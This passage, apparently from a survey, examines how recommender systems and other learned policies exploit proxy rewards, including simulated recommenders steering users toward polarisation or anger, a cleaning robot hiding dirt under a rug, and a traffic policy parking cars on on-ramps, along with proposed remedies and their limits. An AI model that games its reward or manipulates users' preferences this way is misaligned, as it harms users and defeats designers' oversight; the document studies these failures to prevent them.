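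A rough calculation shows why this gets more clicks. Suppose each opposing item raises the click probability by 10% (an illustrative figure). Showing the strong left user only left-wing items produces 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If the system starts with seven right-wing items, those seven get only 0.7 clicks, but they raise the probability to the ceiling, and the other 23 items then get about 17.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned similar rewards, which they take as evidence that safer policies can perform about as well. But the comparison is imperfect because the crude policy also polarises users, if only by chance, since its ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side.

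The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will find and use a polarising effect if one exists. It can't show that people respond this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect in. The tests of remedies described below are also simulations. Sparr (2022) simulated agents with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, and says in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* that the work is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now.

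### Evidence from real users

There is good evidence that a feed can change people's opinions, but much less that any recommender has learned to profit from doing so.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved political opinions on current issues in a conservative direction, but did not change self-reported partisanship. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen attributes the difference to the accounts people followed, which they kept following after the algorithm was switched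 off.

Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms switched the algorithm off and found no political effects. The X results suggest this may be because the algorithm had already influenced users before those experiments began.

Engagement and opinions both changed, but this is not yet evidence of tampering because it does not show that the change in opinions caused the extra engagement. There is also no sign that X's engagement-based ranking optimised for later engagement. A feed can apparently shift opinions without being rewarded for it.

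A rise in engagement after exposure to new content can also have a more benign cause. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks afterwards.

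Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content. In their account, the campaign revealed the demand, and the recommender learned from the new clicks and kept serving related videos, so the system discovered a preference rather than creating one. The two are hard to tell apart in a log, because in both cases a user sees something unfamiliar and then clicks on more of it. Random assignment establishes that the campaign, which was meant to get people to sleep, caused extra use as they stayed up watching videos, but it does not establish whether anyone's tastes changed.

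### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

Researchers had already proposed remedies for reward tampering, a similar-sounding problem in which a system alters its own reward function so that the same results score higher. Those remedies might seem to apply here too, because a user deciding what to click on is somewhat like a reward function.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of them depend on assumptions that recommenders break. The reward function in a recommender is fixed, so a click earns 1 before and after tampering. Tampering instead changes how the user responds, which is part of the environment. Reward tampering also assumes a correct set of reward parameters that the system's actions cannot alter, but a recommendation can alter what the user really wants.

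Three of the proposed remedies require that the hidden parameters have no effect on the next state. For a recommender, this would mean that users' interests do not affect the record of their clicks. A designer could achieve that by leaving users' responses out of the record, but the system would then have nothing to learn from.

A more promising remedy is to build a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the policy for the engagement the model predicts instead of the engagement that occurs. The policy then gains no reward by making the user angrier. However, a user who develops an interest in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old preferences. To fix this, the designer has to separate changes that the system caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

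### Estimating preference shifts before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to test, before a policy reaches users, whether it would gain by changing them.

1. Collect logs of the slates (sets of items) that past policies showed to each user, and the item the user chose from each slate.
2. Train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. Since nobody can observe preferences, a choice model, which is a formula giving the probability of each choice for given preferences, converts the estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training compares that prediction with what the user chose.
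3. Simulate the new policy. It picks a slate, the network and the choice model produce a choice, both go into the history, and the cycle repeats. Many such runs give a forecast of how preferences would move.
4. Define "safe shifts", meaning paths of preferences that the designer is willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues use two: preferences that stay where they started, and "natural" preferences, which they approximate by simulating a recommender that shows items at random.
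5. Measure the distance from the safe shifts. For the items chosen under the new policy, add up how much more they are worth under the preferences it induced than under the safe ones.
6. Penalise that distance in training.

The distance is the expected sum over t of xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ, where xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ the induced preferences and sₜ the safe ones. Suppose items and preferences are vectors of length 1, so that an item's value is the cosine of the angle between them. A policy moves a user's preferences from 130° to 270° and then shows items at 270°. Each item is worth 1 under the new preferences, which ordinary engagement metrics would record as a perfect match, but −0.77 under the initial ones, so the distance from the initial preferences grows by 1.77 per step.

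Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised policy on the sum of three scores for the chosen items, based respectively on users' current, initial and natural preferences. With equal weights, this is equivalent to averaging the scores, or to taking engagement (the current-preference score) and subtracting a third of its difference from each of the other two.

They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences began near 130°. These users behaved more predictably when their preferences were in two other regions, so a policy could gain by shifting their preferences there. The table shows total scores for policies trained and evaluated directly on these users.

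| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training produced the most engagement and items that users would originally have disliked slightly. The penalty reversed both effects, cutting engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this cost slight, but few platforms would agree. The penalised policy's high sum is limited evidence that it serves users better, since the policy was trained to maximise that sum. The sum is a good measure of users' interests only if the safe shifts are well chosen.

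A real platform would have to train and evaluate policies on a learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the estimated sums were 15.15 for the penalised policy and 7.17 for the unpenalised one. On the simulated users themselves, the sums were 15.52 and 3.36. The model ranked the policies correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised, manipulative policy was more than twice the true value. One plausible reason is that a policy trained on a model learns to exploit the model's errors. Such estimates may be good enough for choosing between two policies, but they are a poor basis for declaring either one safe.

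The most important assumption is that the designer knows the choice model. Carroll and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing an item grows with exp(β × value), where β measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. Suppose a user choosing between two items, worth 1 and 0, goes from picking the better one 73% of the time to 88%. Either the preference has doubled in strength or β has doubled, perhaps because the user is paying more attention. The designer cannot tell which from the choices alone, and with the wrong choice model could infer a change in preferences that never happened or miss a real one.

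Carroll and colleagues also tested a somewhat incorrect choice model, and their preference estimates stayed close to the best achievable. They found that errors in predicting choices, which a platform can observe, were a useful warning that the choice model was wrong. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of error in a simulation with ten-step histories.

The definition of "natural" is open to question too. A random recommender is not the same as no recommender, and if most of a platform's catalogue is clickbait, random items will push people towards clickbait. The method also penalises any change outside the trusted list, including changes users would welcome.

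### Making the policy short-sighted

A simpler idea is to stop the policy from planning by setting γ = 0. The policy then gets no reward from changing the user's future interests, and in the steering example it does not steer the user.

However, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting γ to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users want, or by attracting some kinds of user and driving away others.

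In one small test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that maximises only its current reward should always defect, so frequent cooperation shows that it has learned to give up current reward for future reward.

Ordinary learners with γ = 0 passed the test. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. No learner planned ahead, but those that happened to cooperate had higher rewards at the time of selection, so they were copied. A platform that trains short-sighted models and keeps whichever version does best in long A/B tests might select for models that steer users in the same way, although nobody has tested this.

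Q-learning with γ = 0 failed in three of five runs even without such selection. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates right after cooperating, which earns a reward of 0, and defects right after defecting, which earns −0.5, so cooperation looks better to the agent than it is.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner gave up reward now for more later, another learner received the later reward. This "context swapping" largely worked in the small tests. It did not solve the problem in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made predictions more accurate and increased the drift in users' interests.

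Even a truly short-sighted policy can influence people. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-sighted policy shifted preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less far. A short-sighted policy also doesn't account for the later costs of influence, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait. Such policies are also commercially unattractive. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that training a recommender on early signs of retention raised engagement and retention in a long A/B test.

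In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep foresight without the incentive to steer. Their policy optimises only the next step, but its reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The policy then learns only the long-term plans that the overseer thinks are good. That judgement must not depend on what happened after the action, or multi-step reward hacking can return. By this logic, rewarding a recommender for early signs of retention would bring back the incentive to steer, because those signs are observed outcomes. The method does not stop a recommender from showing a single harmful item that gets a high reward. The paper tests it on language models and small grid worlds, not recommenders.

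### Ignoring one causal path

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let the policy plan ahead, but it maximises only the effects of its actions that do not pass through a "delicate" part of the world. They call a part delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, as political beliefs may be. To calculate the effects that remain, the designer simulates the future with users' preferences evolving as they would have under some default action.

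In the steering example, the policy would value the provocative item as if the user were going to stay neutral. That gives 0.3 now plus 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 later, or 4.8 in total, which is less than the 5 for not provoking the user. The policy can still adapt to people who change for other reasons. For example, if a randomly chosen item happens to make the user angry, the policy will then serve the angry items that now get more clicks.

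Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions of the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics.

Removing the incentive to change users is enough only if preferences are also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. If the content that most interests someone also radicalises them, a policy with no incentive to radicalise them will still do so. The method also needs a causal model of the user, and experiments alone cannot identify the effects it relies on when they span more than one step.

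### Which preferences should count

All these remedies compare the user's preferences with some standard, and choosing that standard is partly a moral decision. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a man who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth 100. A policy that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, which he would object to beforehand but approve of afterwards.

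The paper compares eight objectives for such cases and finds a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards changing people into users who are easier to please |
| The user at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The user at the start | Can lock people into their old views |
| The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that point |
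| The user at each moment, if the system leaves their preferences on their natural course | Often allows the system to do almost nothing |
| The user now, looking one step ahead | Still permits clickbait |
| One version of the user, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the user could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

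Recommenders that maximise total engagement are closest to the first row, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Relying on initial preferences can also go wrong, though it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

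The test in the last row is the most cautious. It would rule out converting the man in the conspiracy example, but allow influence that every version of a person would accept. If no action passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system. That question is reasonable for a political news feed but strange for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

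*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of influence instead. The designer sets a budget for how far a user's expected preferences may move from where a baseline policy would have taken them, and a maximum for any single step. These limits could stop a feed from drastically changing someone's preferences in a week, but on their own they would restrict the chess lesson as much as the provocative item. The designer also has to choose the baseline, and the right one may depend on a person's culture and stage of development.

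## What changing the reward can and cannot do

Most remedies for user tampering change the training reward, for instance by subtracting a penalty for shifted preferences. Designers use the same few tools against other kinds of reward hacking: penalties, weighted sums, gates, constraints, and limits on how far a policy may move from a trusted one. Authors often call all of these "reward shaping", which causes confusion because the best-known theorem about reward shaping doesn't cover any of them.

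### Two meanings of reward shaping

In the older and narrower sense of reward shaping, the designer trusts the reward and only wants the policy to learn faster. An agent rewarded only for reaching the exit of a maze may wander for a very long time, so the designer adds intermediate rewards along the way. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) uses this sense, describing shaping as a change that helps learning "without substantially altering the optimal policy".

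In the wider sense of reward shaping, the designer distrusts the reward and changes it to get a different policy. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), for example, modifies reward models learned from users' preferences to limit reward hacking. This kind of change has failed if the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same, so that guarantee is useful only to a designer who trusts the reward.

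In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) also distinguishes adding a term to a reward from replacing the reward, and applies the theorem only to added terms. When a chat assistant learns from a reward model alone, there is no separate original reward for the theorem to apply to.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe if the original reward is right. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

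F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that a policy is best with the extra reward if and only if it is best without it.

To see why, add up the discounted extras along any path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀) whatever the policy did on the way. The return of every policy that starts in the same state therefore changes by the same constant, so the ranking of all policies stays the same.

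If sessions end, the designer also has to set the potential of the end state to zero. Otherwise the shaping leaves a term that depends on where the session stopped, which can change the ranking of policies.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may make an inferior policy the best one unless the designer knows more about how states change and the rewards they give. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. In an example from a Brown University (2024) lecture, a robot footballer with a bonus for reaching the ball vibrates against it and never tries to score.

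A tutoring system could have the same problem. If it receives a bonus whenever a student's estimated mastery rises and no penalty when mastery falls, it can collect more reward by letting the student forget fractions and then teaching them again. With a potential-based bonus, the fall would bring a penalty about as large as the bonus for the earlier rise.

How much a potential speeds up learning depends on how good the guess is. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one that starts with Φ as its estimate of each state's value. (As Bahrpeyma points out, this doesn't automatically hold for neural networks.)

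Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested several potentials on an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings and has to cross a small grid through a gap in a line of lava. The agent learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance had no clear effect on learning speed and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. None of 20 runs learned the task with a progress bonus that did not have the potential form.

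The deaths follow from the rule about end states. The potential was negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where it was zero, so stepping into lava ended the episode and raised the potential to zero at once. Halfway along the route, that step earned about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode the advantage disappears, but an untrained policy reacts to the immediate reward. In a recommender, the equivalent of stepping into lava is a user leaving for good. A team that trained on live users with negative potentials might lose some of them before the policy learned to keep them.

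### Why a potential cannot repair a proxy

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is a bad one. If a change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true objective, it still does so after shaping. So potential-based shaping cannot make a hackable proxy unhackable, as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

In the steering example, a neutral user clicks with probability 0.5 at every step. A provocative item gets a click with probability 0.3 but makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks with probability 0.8 at every later step. At γ = 0.9, steering is therefore worth 7.5 and leaving the user alone is worth 5. Suppose the designer gives the angry state a potential of −10 and the neutral state a potential of 0. The step that makes the user angry then receives an extra reward of 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. At every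 later step the user is still angry, so the extra reward is 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = +1. These later rewards have a discounted value of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, which exactly cancels the initial penalty, so steering is still worth 7.5. A more negative potential would increase the penalty and the discounted value of the later rewards by the same amount.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows the same thing in a trained agent. A simulated robot is meant to carry four patches of dirt to a bin, but it can also hide dirt under a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells with no visible dirt. Osei added a potential that drew the robot towards dirt and then towards the bin. After 500 episodes, the robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor without delivering any dirt.

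### Penalties

To change the policy's choice, the designer needs a penalty that later shaping rewards don't cancel. In the steering example, a one-off penalty for making the user angry has to exceed the total extra reward from steering, which grows with the horizon.

| Discount factor γ | Leave the user alone | Steer | One-off penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 15.5 | 5.5 |
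| 0.99 | 50 | 79.5 | 29.5 |

A team that tests a penalty of 3 at γ = 0.9 will see no steering. If it later raises γ to 0.95, perhaps to give retention more weight, steering is worth 12.5, compared with 10 for not steering, and the problem returns even though the penalty is unchanged.

Alternatively, the penalty can last as long as the effect. If the policy loses 0.3 at every step the user is angry, an angry user yields no more reward than a neutral one, and the policy gains nothing at any horizon by steering users towards anger. However, this penalty also applies to users who arrived angry. If it is above 0.3, the policy gains by turning angry users into neutral ones, which is steering in the other direction. If it is above 0.8, an angry user yields negative reward, and the policy does better if they leave. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* makes the general point that each added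 shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

Osei's second experiment shows how well a penalty can work when the designer knows every exploit. The robot was penalised 2 for each patch it hid and 2 if it ended the episode still holding dirt. Under the final policy, it hid nothing and delivered two of the four patches, though it was holding a third when time ran out.

Two things limit what designers can take from this. First, half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance slipped back towards the unpenalised robot's. The penalty removed the incentive to hide dirt, but the robot apparently needed the demonstrations to learn what to do instead. Second, every patch that stops looking dirty in this small world is either delivered or on the list of exploits,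 so the sensor's gain minus the number of exploits equals the number of deliveries. A designer who can count the exploits therefore already has the true reward, but no platform has such a complete list.

### Weighted sums

Recommenders already rely on weighted sums, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, which let a designer include many aims. But adjusting the weights changes the recommender's behaviour less smoothly than a designer might expect.

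In the earlier example, each display of item A brings 0.3 clicks and helps 0.03 people, while each display of item B brings 0.2 clicks and helps 0.16. If the reward is clicks plus w times people helped, A is best for every w below 0.77 and B for every w above it. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.7 therefore leaves A as the best choice, but raising it to 0.8 switches the choice to B. On a real platform the switch comes at different weights for different users and items, so average behaviour changes more gradually.

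A weighted sum also lets a large gain on one term make up for failure on another. With w = 1, B scores 0.36 and A scores 0.33, so the reward seems to be set correctly. But if a supplier then creates an item that gets 0.9 clicks per display and helps nobody, that item scores highest unless w exceeds 4.4. Weights that suit today's catalogue may fail on items that suppliers create in response to them.

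Reward terms that repeat at every step cause another problem because they accumulate. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 for every item from an unfamiliar source, to encourage variety. Ten such items add 1 to the reward and forty add 4, so the variety term also rewards longer sessions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns about repeated bonuses of this kind. Giving the bonus only once prevents the accumulation, but can still change which sequence of items the policy selects.

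No choice of weights can make up for a missing term. In a pandemic simulator that researchers use to study reward hacking, the proxy reward adds up infections, the severity of restrictions and the smoothness of changes. It leaves out political cost, which has as much weight as infections in the true reward.

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) proposes learning the weights instead of guessing them. The system treats the weights as the action and picks those that maximise a cautious lower bound, used because the data are noisy, on a "North Star" such as long-term retention or growth. But retention is also a proxy, and the method will find weights that exploit it if such weights exist. Checking the weights against a better measure is slow. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) notes that robotics simulators give immediate feedback on a new reward,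 whereas a recommender's designers may wait days or weeks for live results.

### Gates

A gate pays a reward only if some condition holds. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses one in training language models to give varied answers:

reward = r + λ × b × I

Here r is the reward for the answer, b is a bonus for diversity, and I is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A wrong answer therefore earns no bonus, however original it is. The method also caps b, because the model may optimise for the bonus during training even when the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

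A recommender could count a click only if the item passes a quality check. Unlike a weighted sum, the gate doesn't let an enormous number of clicks make up for a failed check. (A hinge on predicted satisfaction is a softer version, which penalises an item only by the amount it falls short of a threshold.)

Gates tolerate random errors well. Suppose the check approves every view that helped the viewer and wrongly approves a random fraction f of the rest. Item A then earns 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9f) per display, and B earns 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2f). B earns more until f reaches about 0.57, so the gate works even if the check wrongly approves half of the views that didn't help.

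The errors don't stay random during training, though. If an item helps nobody but always passes the check, and people click it as often as A, it earns 0.3 and beats both. A check's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a gate. It is more informative to see whether the items with the highest gated reward are any good. A gate also gives an item that barely passes the same reward as one that passes easily, so training doesn't push the policy toward the better one.

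### Constraints with a learned multiplier

Instead of choosing a price for harm, the designer can choose a limit, and ask for the most engagement that keeps some cost at or below d. The usual method turns the limit back into a price. The policy maximises

J(engagement) − λ[J(cost) − d]

where J is the expected return and the multiplier λ is the price of the cost. After each round of training, λ rises if the cost was above d and falls, though never below zero, if the cost was under it.

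A fixed penalty can stop working at a longer horizon. If the designer instead limits the policy to provoking at most 5% of users, training automatically raises the penalty weight λ to about 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and about 5.5 at γ = 0.95. But λ may not settle at these values. In this simple example, the policy steers everyone when λ is slightly too low and no one when it is slightly too high, so training can swing between the two.

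In practice, teams find it hard to choose the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) describes a system that first learns a separate policy for each secondary goal, then maximises the main goal while staying near those policies. Its designers kept the multiplier fixed because they could not specify a sensible limit. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) compares different fixed values, with watch time as the main goal and interactions as secondary goals. A multiplier of 0.00001 was too weak to protect interactions, and 0.0001 gave the best result. Larger values reduced both interactions and watch time, so a stronger constraint can harm the goal it is meant to protect. The method also ran live on a popular platform. But both goals were engagement signals, so these results show that constraints can balance one proxy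 against another, not whether they protect users.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints. This is mostly right, since a policy can exploit a badly measured constraint just as it can exploit a badly measured reward. However, regulators and others outside the engineering team can understand and debate a limit such as "no more than 2% of users regret the session" more readily than a weight such as "w = 0.77". Designers can also set separate limits for different groups of users, as some fairness terms do.

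A limit on the average still allows serious harm to a few people, whereas a hard cap on every session is stricter. In Osei's cleaning world, stopping the robot after K exploits would guarantee that deliveries in every episode are at least the sensor's gain minus K. Osei derived this guarantee but did not train a robot under the cap.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The tools described so far all require the designer to know what might go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* instead requires a base policy whose behaviour the designer already finds acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues reason that people choose a proxy because it works under familiar behaviour. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking then means optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the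 base policy earns.

In one test case, a traffic simulator, the true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes when self-driving cars behave like ordinary drivers. But a policy trained on speed alone parks cars on the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while everyone behind the parked cars waits.

The remedy is to penalise distance from the base policy. Write μ for a policy's occupancy measure, its discounted frequency of each action in each state. The training objective becomes

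J(π, proxy) − λ√χ², with χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)²/μ_base

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The theory sets λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a rescaled version of this objective is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The proof requires the new policy to avoid anything that the base policy never does. If training pushes the bound above zero, the true reward must have risen too, even though nobody measured it.

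In the ten-item catalogue from the discussion of Goodhart's law, the base policy shows all ten items equally, and the correlation between clicks and people helped is 0.56 under that policy. The table includes a later variant from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which trains the policy against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy.

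| Policy, per 1,000 displays | Clicks | People helped | Guaranteed minimum helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (all ten items equally) | 90 | 27 | – |
| Clicks alone (always A) | 300 | 30 | – |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty (A 65%, B 35%) | 265 | 75 | 55 |
| Liu and colleagues' variant (A 62.5%, B 37.5%) | 263 | 79 | 79 |
| Best possible (always B) | 200 | 160 | – |

Either penalty more than doubles the number of people helped compared with rewarding clicks alone, and the only information it uses about who was helped is the single correlation. The resulting policies are still far from the best one, because clicks still favour A.

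The example also shows a weakness in the definition. Showing only A doesn't count as hacking here, because it helps 30 people and the base policy helps 27, even though training passed through policies that helped 95. Almost any policy looks acceptable when compared with a poor base policy. If the base policy shows only A and B, clicks and help move in exactly opposite directions, so clicks no longer qualify as a proxy.

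Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings: the traffic and pandemic simulators, a simulator in which the policy gives insulin to diabetes patients, a chat model, and a small grid world with a tomato-watering robot. They compared it with the standard practice for chat models, which uses a different distance measure (KL divergence) and applies it only to the actions chosen in each state. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

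| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chat model | Tomato robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, close in actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, close in occupancy (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

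Training on the proxy reward alone did very badly in every environment. Adding a penalty that kept the policy's occupancy close to the base policy's gave better results than the base policy in every environment. In the insulin task, the penalty recovered about 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it recovered only 11%.

Comparing actions alone fails over long horizons because small differences add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time acts almost identically to the base policy, yet the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Steering works the same way, since at γ = 0.9 a single provocative item at the start moves 90% of the discounted visits into the angry state. For the chat model, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing state visits because each reply is a separate problem. The small gain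 there comes from using χ², which penalises very unusual behaviour more heavily than KL does.

These figures are probably optimistic. As Liu and colleagues point out, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, which a real designer cannot do. Liu and colleagues also found that the network that estimates the distance was undertrained, so the policy still visited states that the base policy never reached. More training reduced this, and their own variant did better against the worst-case reward while remaining competitive on the true one. They had to choose r by trial because no principled method exists, and their values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A platform could choose r somewhat better by following up a random sample of its current users and measuring how well the proxy tracks their outcomes.

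None of the five settings is a recommender. On most platforms the obvious base policy is the current ranking, which already optimises engagement, and staying close to it preserves whatever harm it does. The penalty can also detect a change in users only if the state records it. For example, the occupancy measure can't reflect a shift from calm users to angry ones if the state doesn't distinguish them.

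### Two modules with opposite rewards

Another option is to train two learners with conflicting rewards. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender built from two modules. The "PutIn" module receives +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when they reject it. The "PutOut" module receives +1 when the user avoids content and −1 for prolonged use.

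Livella and colleagues tested it on simulated users who, like those in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, have an impulsive side and a planning side. These users also learn from experience. At each step they can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or use social media, where a short visit has a 50% chance of becoming a long one with unpleasant after-effects. For each type of user, the researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps. For comparison, they used a recommender with two PutIn modules.

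With two PutIn modules, most users for whom the content was largely addictive ended up addicted, while those for whom it was mostly harmless gradually left. Hardly anyone settled into moderate use. Replacing one PutIn module with PutOut reduced addiction and produced more moderate users, but over time many people left the platform. PutOut's reward may partly explain this, because a user who has left avoids all content.

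Slowing PutIn's learning helped because it gave PutOut time to adapt and to discourage the step from short visits to long ones. Livella and colleagues then let both modules learn from every interaction, so that feedback to one also updated the other. This "paired training" made moderate use more stable and substantially reduced addiction across all types of user. It still worked when they increased the number of items from 4 to 16.

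They report that the paired version did not sacrifice engagement. That would make it much easier to persuade a platform to adopt it than Carroll and colleagues' preference-shift penalty, which cut engagement by 30% in simulation. But these simulated users are far simpler than real ones. They have no friends on the platform, and the items have no subject matter. Some users also stayed addicted under difficult conditions. A live version would also need a definition of "prolonged" use. As designed, PutOut would count the second hour of a two-hour lecture as a failure.

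## Rewarding a prediction: satisfaction models and ranking models

A reward that is gated on satisfaction, or that includes it in a weighted sum, needs a satisfaction score for every item a user watches or reads. Users answer few surveys, so a model has to predict most of these scores, and the policy can exploit the model's errors.

### Surveys that few people answer

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a satisfaction reward that Google researchers tested on a large commercial platform. Xu, Badam and colleagues had already outlined the design in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021).

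The platform shows surveys to all users at the same rate. Each survey asks the user to rate one item from their recent history on a scale of one to five. The platform can't interrupt users after every item, and they answer about 2% of the surveys, so only one interaction in thousands gets a rating.

A system can infer satisfaction from behaviour, but completion, the share of an item that someone finishes, is only a rough guide. Christakopoulou and colleagues compared ratings with completion in more than two million interactions. Items with higher ratings had higher median completion, but completion varied widely among items with the same rating, and people who completed the same share of an item often differed in satisfaction. Completion also doesn't show whether someone found an item misleading, or useful later on.

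Adding the ratings to the reward where they exist would not help much either, because too few interactions have ratings to affect what the policy learns.

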